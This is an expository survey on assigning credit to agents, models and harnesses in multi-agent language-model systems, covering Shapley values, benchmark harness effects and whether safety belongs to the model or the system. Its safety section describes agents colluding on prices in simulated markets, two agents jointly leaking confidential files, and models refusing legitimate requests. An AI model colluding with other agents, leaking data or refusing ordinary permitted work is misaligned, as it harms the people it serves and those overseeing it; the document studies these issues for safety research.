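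ShapleyFlow never leaves a component's place empty, so every coalition can run. Deleting agents is harder because a system without its final agent may produce nothing. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a stock-trading system of seven language-model agents. Three analysts study news, prices and company accounts. Three more agents turn the analyses into an optimistic, a pessimistic and a neutral outlook, and a trader makes the decision.

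A coalition is viable only if it contains the trader, at least one analyst, and a path from an analyst to the trader. Every other coalition scores zero without being run. There are seven ways to include at least one analyst and seven ways to include at least one outlook agent, so 49 of the 128 coalitions are viable. The experimenters also set the model's sampling temperature to zero and assumed that an agent given the same input would return the same output. This let them reuse outputs across coalitions, which cut the number of model calls from 448 to 73.

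HiveMind gives a coalition that can't trade a score of zero, which ranks it above a coalition that loses money. This happens because HiveMind's score is the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's return above the risk-free rate by the variability of its returns, and is negative for a system that loses money. A score of zero makes sense when the measure is a success rate, because zero is then the worst possible result.

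Suppose all 49 viable coalitions scored −1. The trader's Shapley value would be −0.64 and each other agent's would be −0.06, because no coalition can lose money without the trader. HiveMind selects the agent with the lowest value and rewrites its prompt if that value is below a threshold. After a bad week, it could pick the trader even if an analyst had misread the news. Lu and colleagues object more generally that scoring nonviable coalitions at zero may confuse an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

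Xia and colleagues compared the trading system with and without prompt revisions for four technology stocks over two three-month periods. Returns were higher with the revisions in all eight comparisons. But they did not try revising a randomly chosen agent's prompt, so the gains may come from revising prompts at all rather than from choosing the right agent.

### Credit from a single run

Jiang and colleagues' semantic cooperative games calculate contributions from the transcript of one run, without running coalitions of agents. A language model takes each part of the output that earned marks and traces its content back through the agents that introduced, passed on or transformed it. This identifies the sets of agents that were sufficient to produce each part, and the Shapley formula then uses these sets to divide the marks among the agents.

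In one example, agent B finds a key piece of evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E writes the answer from B's version. The trace may suggest that either B and E or all three agents are sufficient to produce the answer. Since B and E suffice, the method drops the larger set and splits the credit equally between B and E. C gets no credit, even though it rewrote the evidence.

Unlike coalition scores, the method identifies which content the answer used. In a test with three agents and 50 medical questions, its rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with those from exact Shapley values, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out. The method needed one run per question instead of seven. However, Jiang and colleagues designed this test so that the agents worked independently, the case where the two kinds of value should agree.

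A transcript shows what an agent used, but not what it would have done without it. If E could have found the evidence by itself, the system would lose nothing without B. The credit also depends on the language model's reading of the transcript. The paper doesn't claim that there is a single correct map of who supported what, though it reports that different models' maps led to similar credits.

### Two identical solvers

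Leave-one-out and the Shapley value differ most when components are duplicates. Suppose a system has two identical solvers, and it scores 40 with either one or both. Removing one solver doesn't change the score, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 0. The Shapley value averages what each solver adds over the two orders in which they can join. The first to join adds 40 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 20.

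Both results can mislead. An engineer who deletes every component with a leave-one-out score of 0 will delete both solvers and lose all 40 points. She can avoid this by measuring again after each deletion. If she pays for a second solver because its Shapley value is 20, she will gain no points.

Lu and colleagues ran into this problem on WorkBench, a test of office tasks such as sending emails and updating customer records. Two of their five specialist agents had the same role, and adding the second did not improve performance. Leave-one-out gave most of the agents scores near zero, while the Shapley value captured what they added to smaller teams.

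Duplicates also affect the credit of other components. If the running example gets a second, identical solver that adds nothing, the system still scores 70. But the planner's and checker's Shapley values each rise from 6.7 to 9.2, and the solvers' combined value falls from 56.7 to 51.7. The planner gains because it is now more likely to join after a solver. Grouping the solvers and using the Owen value restores the planner's 6.7, but the engineer has to know that the solvers are duplicates.

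### Coalitions that nobody would deploy

In half the orders in the running example, the planner joins before the solver and adds nothing, which lowers its credit. This seems odd, because no one would deploy a planner without a solver. If the solver always joined first, it would get 40 points, and the planner and the checker would get 15 each.

A component can have a positive Shapley value and still lower the score of a combination that people would be likely to use. *More Is Not Always Better* tests Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA with 32 combinations of components. The half without tool use have an average F1 score of 0.043, against 0.204 for the other half, so anyone using this system would start with tool use. Adding reflection to tool use alone lowered the average score over ten repetitions from 0.233 to 0.193, even though reflection has a Shapley value of +0.004.

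One reply is that unrealistic coalitions belong in the calculation when its purpose is to divide credit. The solver gets more than 40 points because the planner and the checker are useless without it, and a supplier of solvers could fairly insist that this dependence count. But someone who wants to predict the effect of a change should give weight only to coalitions she might run.

### Conditions that do not fit the question

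The four conditions raise a similar problem. Suppose a firm wants to know how many points it would lose by cancelling its licence for the planner. The answer is 10, not the Shapley value of 6.7, which doesn't match what the planner adds to any coalition. The firm also doesn't need the credits to add up to 70, because it isn't dividing anything.

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that its conditions are at least explicit, so a critic has to say which one she rejects. Someone who thinks the solver deserves more than an equal share of each interaction can drop symmetry and use a weighted Shapley value. If the solver has three times the weight of each other component, the planner and the checker get 3 points each and the solver gets 64. The credits still add up to 70, but the weights have to be based on something outside the table, such as what each component cost to build.

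## Why do different tests give the same component different credit?

In the running example, removing the solver lowers the system's score by 70 points and removing the planner lowers it by 10. If an engineer instead keeps all three components but switches one to a cheaper model, the score drops by 5 points when that component is the solver and by 15 when it is the planner. The solver matters seven times as much as the planner by the first test and a third as much by the second.

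Both tests are valid. The system can't answer anything without a solver, but in this example a cheap model can follow a good plan almost as well as an expensive one. Although the system can work without a planner, a bad plan causes the solver to make mistakes. The system scores 55 with a cheap planner and 60 with none, so an engineer who wants to save money would do better to remove the planner than to downgrade it.

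### Intervention, weighting and score

Lu and colleagues argue that a component's credit score depends on three choices. The first is the intervention, which could be deleting the component, giving it another model, rewriting its prompt, or asking a language model to imagine its absence. The second is how much weight each coalition of components gets in the average, which is where leave-one-out and the Shapley value differ. The third is what to measure, which could be the system's success rate, the number of tokens it uses, or a rating of its ethics.

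Their notation lists the components that the experimenter has changed. If *v*(T) is the system score after she applies the intervention to every component in T, the leave-one-out credit of component *i* is

*v*(*i* changed) − *v*(nothing changed).

A positive score therefore means that the intervention helps. The solver scores −70 and the planner −10 under removal, and they score −5 and −15 with the cheaper model. The Shapley values also change sign, so the planner's 6.7 becomes −6.7. A high score under removal means the system is better off without the component, while a high score under prompt rewriting means the component's prompt is worth rewriting. The paper is a preprint, and an earlier version used the opposite sign, so anyone comparing the two versions has to reverse one set of scores.

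For systems that stop working without one of their components, *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) offers an alternative to deletion called retention, which keeps the agent in the system and averages over what it usually does. Retention works for every system, but it compares an agent's output with its usual outputs, whereas deletion compares having the agent with not having it.

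*The Trace Is the State* (2026) makes a similar distinction for messages. Deleting an agent changes the input of every later agent that reads its messages, so the credit includes the value of having the agent there at all. This adds the same amount to every message the agent could have sent at that point, so the ranking of those messages stays the same, but comparisons between different agents can mislead.

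### Removal and replacement

Lu and colleagues tested these choices on four benchmarks. In PlanCraft, agents craft items in a game modelled on Minecraft, and in WorkBench they do office tasks. In BrowseComp-Plus, they answer research questions from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and in LiveCodeBench they solve competitive programming problems. Each team had four or five specialist agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

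The teams used four communication layouts. In the independent layout, each agent attempts the whole task alone. In the decentralised layout, the agents share their findings as equals. The centralised layout adds an orchestrator, and the specialists receive information only from it. The hybrid layout has an orchestrator too, but its specialists can share findings with each other. For each benchmark, the experimenters used 100 tasks to calculate credit, 100 to improve prompts and another 200 to test what happened when they acted on the credit.

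Removing the orchestrator hurt performance in every layout that had one, with Shapley values between −16 and −34 points. Replacing its model with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, had little effect, with values between −4 and +3. The teams needed something to hand out the work, but either model could do that about equally well.

The coding agent on LiveCodeBench was different in that its role was indispensable and its model also mattered. It was the only agent that could write to the solution, so every coalition without it scored zero. The Shapley values for removing it were −62 and −64 points in the independent and decentralised layouts, and replacing its model lowered success in all four layouts.

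To measure how evenly a test spreads credit, Lu and colleagues used normalized entropy. They ignored the signs of the scores and converted their sizes into shares *p* that add up to 1. For *n* agents,

entropy = −(the sum of *p* × log *p*) / log *n*.

The result is 1 if every agent has an equal share and 0 if one agent has everything. The Shapley values in the running example (56.7, 6.7 and 6.7) give 0.56. The table shows the entropy of the Shapley values in the centralised layout.

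| Benchmark | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| WorkBench | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.48 | 0.75 |

Replacement spread the credit more evenly than removal on all four benchmarks, and also in the hybrid layout. This didn't always hold without an orchestrator. In the decentralised layout on PlanCraft, the entropy was 0.71 for removal and 0.47 for replacement. Entropy also doesn't measure the size of the effects. The median effect of replacing an agent's model was only 1.2 points, and scores that small can look evenly spread when they are mostly noise.

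### How much the orchestrator's model matters

Other experiments appear to contradict the finding that the orchestrator's model makes little difference. *OptAgent* (2026), which describes a system for managing buildings, tested five sizes of orchestrator with five sizes of specialist. Across the 25 pairings, accuracy depended mainly on the orchestrator. But the accuracy figure averages scores for planning, choosing an agent, choosing a tool and filling in the tool's parameters. The orchestrator normally does the planning and chooses the agent, so the choice of score probably explains part of the result.

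Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, also concluded that the orchestrator's capacity drives performance. They tested Qwen3 models on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools such as web search. With an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that reasoned before acting, the system scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 per cent with specialists of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters respectively.

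However, most of the orchestrator's effect came from switching its reasoning on, which raised the score from 12.7 to 23.0 per cent with 8-billion-parameter specialists. Making the orchestrator larger helped less, and in one comparison, with reasoning on and the same specialists, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters lowered the score from 24.8 to 21.2 per cent. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' result if GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B both delegate well enough that the difference between them doesn't affect the score.

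A more capable model can be worse in a particular role. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) tested 81 pairings of a planner and a solver on HotpotQA. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model on its own but the worst planner. The system got 31.71 per cent of the questions right with Opus in both roles, and 74.27 per cent with the much smaller Ministral 3 8B as planner and Opus as solver. When Opus was the planner, it often answered from memory, so the solver never used its search tools. A different prompt might have prevented this, so the result applies to Opus with that prompt and that solver.

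MetaGPT, a system that writes software, is a real case close to the invented one. Its Product Manager agent writes the requirements document. *Agent That Matters* calls this agent a dominant veto player under removal. A veto player is a member without whom a coalition achieves nothing. The earlier version of Lu and colleagues' paper tested keeping the Product Manager's role but switching its model from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3 Coder 30B. The success rate on a set of Python problems rose by 22 points. So the system depended heavily on having a Product Manager and did better with a different model in the role. Qwen3 Coder is built for programming, so it may be better at this work than the model it replaced. The two papers are too similar in title and method to count as independent evidence.

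The results of replacement also depend on the substitute. Lu and colleagues repeated the PlanCraft experiment with five substitutes of 3 to 32 billion parameters, this time replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The ranking of the agents changed with the substitute, especially near the bottom. Replacing the model in three agents with Llama-3.1-8B kept the team near its original success rate, while Qwen3 models of similar or larger size lowered it by 5 or 6 points. Agents running on Llama-3.2-3B produced almost no useful actions, so using that model as the substitute was close to removing the agent.

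### Imagined removal

Running a system again without one of its agents is expensive, so some researchers use a language model to predict the result. Lu and colleagues give a judge model the transcripts of a completed run, label each agent active or removed, and have the model predict whether the active agents alone would have succeeded. On PlanCraft, a leave-one-out calculation over all four layouts cost about $3 with a judge and $213 when agents were actually removed.

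The judges' verdicts disagreed with real execution on 30 to 52 per cent of PlanCraft cases. In the centralised layout, GPT-5-mini ranked the coalitions in roughly the right order. Its rank correlation was 0.74, nearly as high as the 0.76 to 0.86 from repeating the real removals. But its estimates of the success rates were much less accurate than guessing the average every time. In the hybrid layout, even its ranking was no better than chance.

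More capable judges didn't reliably help, and neither did asking a judge to follow a rubric, revise its answer or vote over several attempts. In the centralised and hybrid layouts, these variants overestimated success by 43 to 47 percentage points on average, when the true success rates averaged 11 to 15 per cent.

One likely reason is that a transcript still contains the effects of the removed agent. If the planner told the solver what to do, the solver's messages still reflect that help even when the judge ignores the planner's messages. The LiveCodeBench results fit this explanation. The judges correctly gave coalitions without the coding agent a success rate near zero when the agents worked independently, but gave the same coalitions much higher rates when the agents communicated.

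But independence wasn't enough on BrowseComp-Plus, where the independent teams rarely succeeded and every judge ranked the coalitions in nearly the reverse of the true order. Jiang and colleagues had more success with transcripts, but only for agents that worked independently, so their result doesn't show that a transcript is enough when agents influence one another.

### When leave-one-out is enough

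Lu and colleagues found that the choice of weighting usually mattered less than the choice of intervention. Averaged over benchmarks and layouts, the rank correlation between leave-one-out and the Shapley value was 0.82 for removal, 0.77 for prompt rewriting and 0.63 for replacement. For removal, the two methods agreed most in layouts with an orchestrator, where both consistently gave the orchestrator the most negative score.

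The agreement broke down on WorkBench, where two of the specialists were duplicates. For removal, the correlation was 0.50 in the independent layout and 0.10 in the decentralised one, compared with 0.90 in the centralised one. Duplicates get leave-one-out scores near zero, and the order of such small scores is largely due to chance. Repeating the experiment with DeepSeek agents gave a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.10. Jiang and colleagues left redundant teams out of their main test because a poor result there would mostly reflect this weakness of leave-one-out.

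Where leave-one-out and the Shapley value agree, leave-one-out requires much less computing. On PlanCraft, calculating credit by removal took 81 million tokens with leave-one-out and 267 million with the Shapley value. Across the four benchmarks, the Shapley value used 2.2 to 3.3 times as many tokens as leave-one-out for removal and 5 to 12 times as many for replacement. The difference is larger for replacement because every coalition runs the same number of agents.

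Lu and colleagues also checked whether the two rankings led to different results in practice. They applied each intervention to the top-ranked agent, then to the top two, and so on, and averaged the success rates. A typical average was 38 per cent, and ranking by leave-one-out gave an average only 0.4 points lower than ranking by the Shapley value. The largest gap in any setting was 4 points. By contrast, changing the intervention and the layout could move the average on a single benchmark from 26 to 49 per cent.

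This comparison somewhat understates the difference between the rankings because the average includes the results of changing no agents and of changing all of them, which are the same for every ranking. The teams also had only four to six agents, with fixed roles and connections. A larger team is likely to have more agents that can cover for one another, and leave-one-out did worst when agents could do this.

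### Choosing which prompt to rewrite

HiveMind, the trading system, rewrites the prompts of agents with low Shapley values, which it calculates by removing agents. Lu and colleagues compared this rule with ranking agents by the effect of their new prompts. They used GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer, to write the new prompts. The coding agent's new prompt, for example, added a step-by-step procedure and lessons from earlier failures.

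They rewrote the prompts of the top one, two or three agents in each ranking. On average, choosing agents by the leave-one-out effect of their new prompts gave success rates 2 to 6 points higher on every benchmark than choosing them by removal. Choosing them by the Shapley value of the new prompts gave results that differed from leave-one-out by less than one point on average. The advantage over removal was clearest on WorkBench, where rewriting the top-ranked agent's prompt raised success by 11 points, compared with 4 under the removal ranking. It was smaller and less consistent on BrowseComp-Plus.

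The coding agent shows why the rankings differ. Removing it did more damage than any other change to a specialist, but giving it a better prompt gained only 2 or 3 points.

The better ranking takes more work, because an engineer has to write a new prompt for every agent before she can measure the effects and rank the agents. Even once she has written them all, she may do better to use only some of them. In 8 of the 14 settings tested, success peaked before every agent had its new prompt, and using all the new prompts raised token use by 23 to 201 per cent. On WorkBench, rewriting the two top-ranked prompts gave 15 of the 18 points gained from rewriting all six.

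### Accuracy and ethics in a medical system

The choice of score can change the ranking of components even when the intervention and the weighting stay the same. Lu and colleagues studied MDTeamGPT, a system of language-model agents that imitates a medical consultation. One agent assigns each case to specialists, the specialists discuss it, and a lead physician summarizes the discussion. Other agents review the reasoning and check that the advice is safe and ethical. The researchers replaced each agent's model in turn and measured the effect on diagnostic accuracy and on answers to questions about medical ethics.

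The two scores ranked the agents in nearly opposite orders. In the earlier version's figures, keeping the specialists on their original model raised accuracy by 1.6 points compared with using the substitute but lowered the ethics score by 6. Keeping the safety reviewer on its original model raised the ethics score by 8 points and hardly affected accuracy. When the experimenters then replaced the models of three agents that seemed to lower the ethics score and add little to accuracy, the ethics score rose by 4 points and accuracy held steady.

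These effects are small for the size of the tests. Lu and colleagues list 100 questions for diagnosis and 200 for ethics, half of them open-ended and marked by a language model. On 100 questions, 1.6 points is less than two answers, so the agents' accuracy ranking could easily change with another sample. The ethics effects are larger, at about 12 answers for the specialists and 16 for the safety reviewer, but they come from only one system and depend partly on a model's marking.

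## Do capability and safety belong to the model or to the whole system?

People usually credit an AI system's results to its model, even when a harness manages the model's memory and tools. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one and 99.9 per cent with the other.

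### One model with two harnesses

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and its score depends partly on how many actions it takes compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this condensing "compaction").

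| Reasoning effort | Standard (per cent) | Provider Adapter (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when both harnesses use maximum effort. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points with the Standard harness and only 1.9 with the Provider Adapter, partly because a score of 96.7 leaves little room to improve. ARC Prize reports a single run, so differences of a point or two in the right-hand column mean little.

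OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why the harness might matter this much. The researchers examined an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. They published scores only for the two changes together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

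ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI replies that it trains and sells its models with retained reasoning, so testing them without it measures a setup its customers don't use. The Standard score is more useful for comparing developers' models, and the Provider Adapter score is more useful for deciding what to build with Astra.

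The dispute grew when people confused the model with the whole system. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness. OpenAI had declared the start of the AGI era, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. TNW adds that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent, while OpenAI sells a model. However, the system's adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so a customer can assemble a similar system.

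### Why the model has no single share

An invented table shows the difficulty with fewer complications. Models A and B each run in a plain harness and a rich one.

| | Plain harness | Rich harness | Gain from the rich harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| Gain from model B | 10 | 30 | |

Replacing model A with model B adds 10 points in the plain harness and 30 in the rich one. Changing both the model and the harness adds 50 points. The model change alone would add 10 and the harness change alone 20. The other 20 come from an interaction, because they appear only when model B runs in the rich harness. The model's share of the gain could therefore be 10 or 30 points, depending on whether the model or the harness changes first. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives the model 20 points, although changing the model doesn't add 20 points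 in either harness.

If a company reports only that its old system scored 40 and its new one scores 90, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the harness. Comparing Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 7.8 has the same problem. Astra's Standard score of 62.7, the fair comparison with Sol's, allows one split, in which the new model adds 54.9 points and the new harness then adds 37.2. Splitting the gain in the other order would require Sol's score on the same games with the Provider Adapter, and neither ARC Prize's announcement nor TNW's article gives it. Sol's 38.3 isn't a substitute because it comes from the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder.

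A harness that does enough for the models might even hide the difference between them. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which officially scores 30.16 per cent. This is a harness maker's claim about its own product. If the result holds up on the same games, Opus 5 and Astra are more than 30 points apart with the Standard harness but score almost the same with harnesses that do more for them.

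### What a full crossing can estimate

Researchers can separate these effects by running every model in every harness, several times each. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, use the formula

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation.

In the invented table, the overall average is 60. Model B averages 70, so its effect is +10, and the rich harness averages 75, so its effect is +15. Adding both effects to the overall average gives a predicted score of 85 for model B in the rich harness. The actual score is 90, so the interaction for that pair is +5. This is the same interaction as the 20 points above, but the number is smaller because the formula measures from the overall average instead of from model A in the plain harness.

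Squaring the effects and adding them up over the table attributes 29 per cent of the variation to the model, 64 per cent to the harness and 7 per cent to their interaction. An interaction with this small a share can still triple the gain from a better model. Researchers who run each pairing of model and harness only once also can't tell interaction from chance, which is why Wang and colleagues repeated their runs.

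One study tested five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, running each combination three times for a total of 8,025 runs. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. On questions about long patient histories, the model Gemma4-26B scored 0.49 in a harness called ZeroClaw and 0.77 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. No harness was best for every model and task.

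The harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good their answers were on questions they all answered. This makes sense because the harness controls when a run ends, and a run that ends early may leave no answer to grade.

The figure of a quarter applies to these models and harnesses. If Wang and colleagues had added some much weaker models, the model's share would probably have risen, even with the same harnesses. Lewontin made the same objection to dividing the causes of height.

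Public leaderboards rarely include results for every harness on every benchmark. If each benchmark has its own harness, a low score could mean that the harness is poor in general or that it is poorly suited to that benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) addresses this by using harnesses that appear on several benchmarks, including one that appears on eight. These shared harnesses link results across benchmarks, but the estimates for the other harnesses depend on the assumption that harnesses are statistically similar.

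Testing several models in several harnesses can also mislead if the experiment is small. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for three models in four harnesses on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Changing the harness moved GPT-4o's success rate by 27 points, and one harness tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. But each combination of model and harness attempted only 15 tasks, once each. The gap between the Claude models grew from one task to three, so the apparent interaction between model and harness rests on two tasks. The finding that one harness was worst is more convincing because it held for all three models.

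### Team layout

Adding agents also changes the system without changing the model. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with the four team layouts that Lu and colleagues also used: independent, decentralised, centralised and hybrid. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of those models on two more, for 260 configurations in total. They kept the tools and prompts the same and gave each team about as many steps in total as the single agent had.

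The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with two of the layouts. For example, +80.8 per cent in finance means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1.

| Benchmark | Single agent (per cent) | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | +0.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | −19.2% | +1.7% |
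| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2 | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | −1.2% | −11% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in a game) | 56.8 | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The average change across all benchmarks and layouts was −0.3 per cent, but this is a poor guide to any particular task. In finance, one agent can read company filings while another searches the news, and the orchestrator combines what they find. In PlanCraft, a single agent can look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. A team splits this work into jobs such as checking an inventory that every agent can already see, and uses its limited steps to send messages.

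The benefit also depended on the model. In finance, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5 per cent as single agents and Google's 28.0, a gap of 18.5 points. In centralised teams, the averages were 79 and 74 respectively, a gap of about 5 points. A company that planned to use teams but tested only single agents would have greatly overestimated the advantage of OpenAI's models.

Kim and colleagues also tried to predict the scores. They found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Their formula correctly predicted the best layout for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, but it explained only 37 per cent of the variation in scores on held-out data. A simpler formula with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 per cent, so the detailed measurements of how agents coordinate added very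 little. The software and command-line results are less certain than the others because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

### A result for the whole pipeline

When researchers test only the complete system, they should make claims only about that system. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAWNI, a pipeline of eight agents that turns a vague request into a detailed prompt. One agent searches the web for good practice, another questions the user, and others draft, judge and revise the prompt. The user then gives the finished prompt to an ordinary chatbot.

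Four people each attempted a complex task twice, first with a chatbot alone and later with PAWNI. Their average rating of output quality rose from 4.0 to 6.5 out of 7, and their reported workload fell from 39.6 to 21.7 out of 100. Sankar and colleagues call these results exploratory. They argue that the fixed order put PAWNI at a disadvantage, but practice on the first day could just as well have helped people on the second.

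In the logs, the judging agent gave the first drafts an average of 4.0 out of 10 and the final prompts 9.3. But the agent that wrote the final prompts was told to include all 18 elements the judge checked for, so a higher score was expected and doesn't show that the judge improved the chatbot's answers. Sankar and colleagues write that they don't know what would have happened without the web search, with one judging model instead of four, or with a fixed questionnaire in place of the questioning agent. They therefore make claims only about the pipeline as a whole, and say that learning more would require removing or replacing agents.

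Even "the pipeline" leaves out the user, who can be part of the system that produces a result. One participant began with a travel plan for two people. When PAWNI flagged the budget as too small, he changed it to a trip for one, so his two outputs were for different requests.

### Safety and context

Context matters at least as much for safety. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to persuade them to open a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which is not part of the model's input. A model that refused to write any email usable for phishing would therefore also refuse legitimate requests for ordinary emails.

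They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most questions an attacker would ask are about general biology, so a model couldn't refuse them all without also refusing legitimate researchers. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners, lists of harmful websites and checks for suspicious account activity. They think people prefer to treat safety as a property of the model partly because relying on outside defences would complicate legal responsibility.

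Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they accept that it is weaker for problems such as bias and accidents. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children. These are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that safety work sometimes belongs at the level of the model and sometimes at that of the system or its surroundings, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider work on models useless. There are at least three good reasons to test a model separately.

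One reason to test the model itself is that thousands of products may run on it, and a fault in it can reach them all. If a model often gives wrong answers about how to vote, it is more efficient to find this once than to wait for each product's developer to notice.

Safety also depends on the model itself when its weights are open, because anyone can then run it in their own harness, without the developer's filters or account checks. The developer's last chance to change the model is before release. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much risk the release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. That comparison is sensible, but the answer can change with each new model.

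The third reason is dangerous knowledge. A model that can give expert help with a weapon brings that ability to any system that exposes it. Testing can find such knowledge, but a poor result in one harness doesn't show that it is absent. Astra's Standard score alone understated what it could do with better memory. To find the worst a model could do, testers therefore need to try the strongest harnesses an attacker might plausibly build. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want testers to build better attack systems, so that defenders get early warning.

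### Unsafe systems made of safe parts

Testing every component separately can't guarantee that the system is safe. Suppose one agent can read confidential files and another can send messages outside the company, but neither can do both. Neither can leak the files alone, but together they can. If a leak counts as 1 and no leak as 0, each agent scores 0 alone and the pair scores 1, so the harm comes entirely from their interaction.

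*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal proof for cases like this, in which a forbidden result requires two capabilities at once. Tracing what each capability leads to by itself misses the danger.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents that can run programs. It defines a system as unsafe if any agent ever requests a dangerous program. The proof constructs two families of numbered agents. Each agent is safe alone, but a pair with one agent from each family is unsafe exactly when their numbers match. An evaluator could test every agent alone and many pairs without finding an unsafe one. The paper also points out that a whole system can be treated as one bigger agent, so anyone who can assess single agents could in principle assess the system the same way.

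These proofs rely on small constructed examples, so they don't show how often real combinations fail. Simulated markets provide some evidence about language models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites experiments in which agents with individual safety instructions settled on collusive prices, and others in which agents kept prices well above the competitive level without communicating explicitly. Testing one agent alone could hardly reveal this behavior, because collusion requires at least two agents.

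*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much harnesses change the results of safety tests. It tested six models for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and needless refusal. Each model answered directly and in three harnesses, for 60,112 scored evaluations in total. Two harnesses lowered the average score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question among several workers and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

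Harness type explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in results, but it had large and opposite effects on some models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. A developer who relied on the average effect and tested only the bare models would miss both changes.

Some of these changes may not reflect a difference in how safely the system behaves. When map-reduce split up multiple-choice questions, it usually left out the answer options, so the workers answered open-ended questions instead. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between the two formats changed scores on several tests by about 5 to 20 points, though each format was also marked differently. He recommends testing each configuration that people will use. For the map-reduce system, testers would also need to check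 what question each worker receives before treating a lower score as a loss of safety.

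## Can credit be assigned to parts inside a neural network?

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on the parts inside a single model as on the agents, models and surrounding software discussed so far, and with more control. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues point out in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that researchers can read and change any value a network computes, which is rarely possible in other complex systems. Assigning credit is still difficult because a network has an enormous number of parts, and no engineer gave them known jobs, as one would with a planner.

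A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, it passes a vector (a long list of numbers) up through the stack, and each layer adds to it. A layer usually has two blocks. The attention block contains heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The other block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activity, from the vector, and adds a fixed pattern multiplied by that number. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit makes a token more probable.

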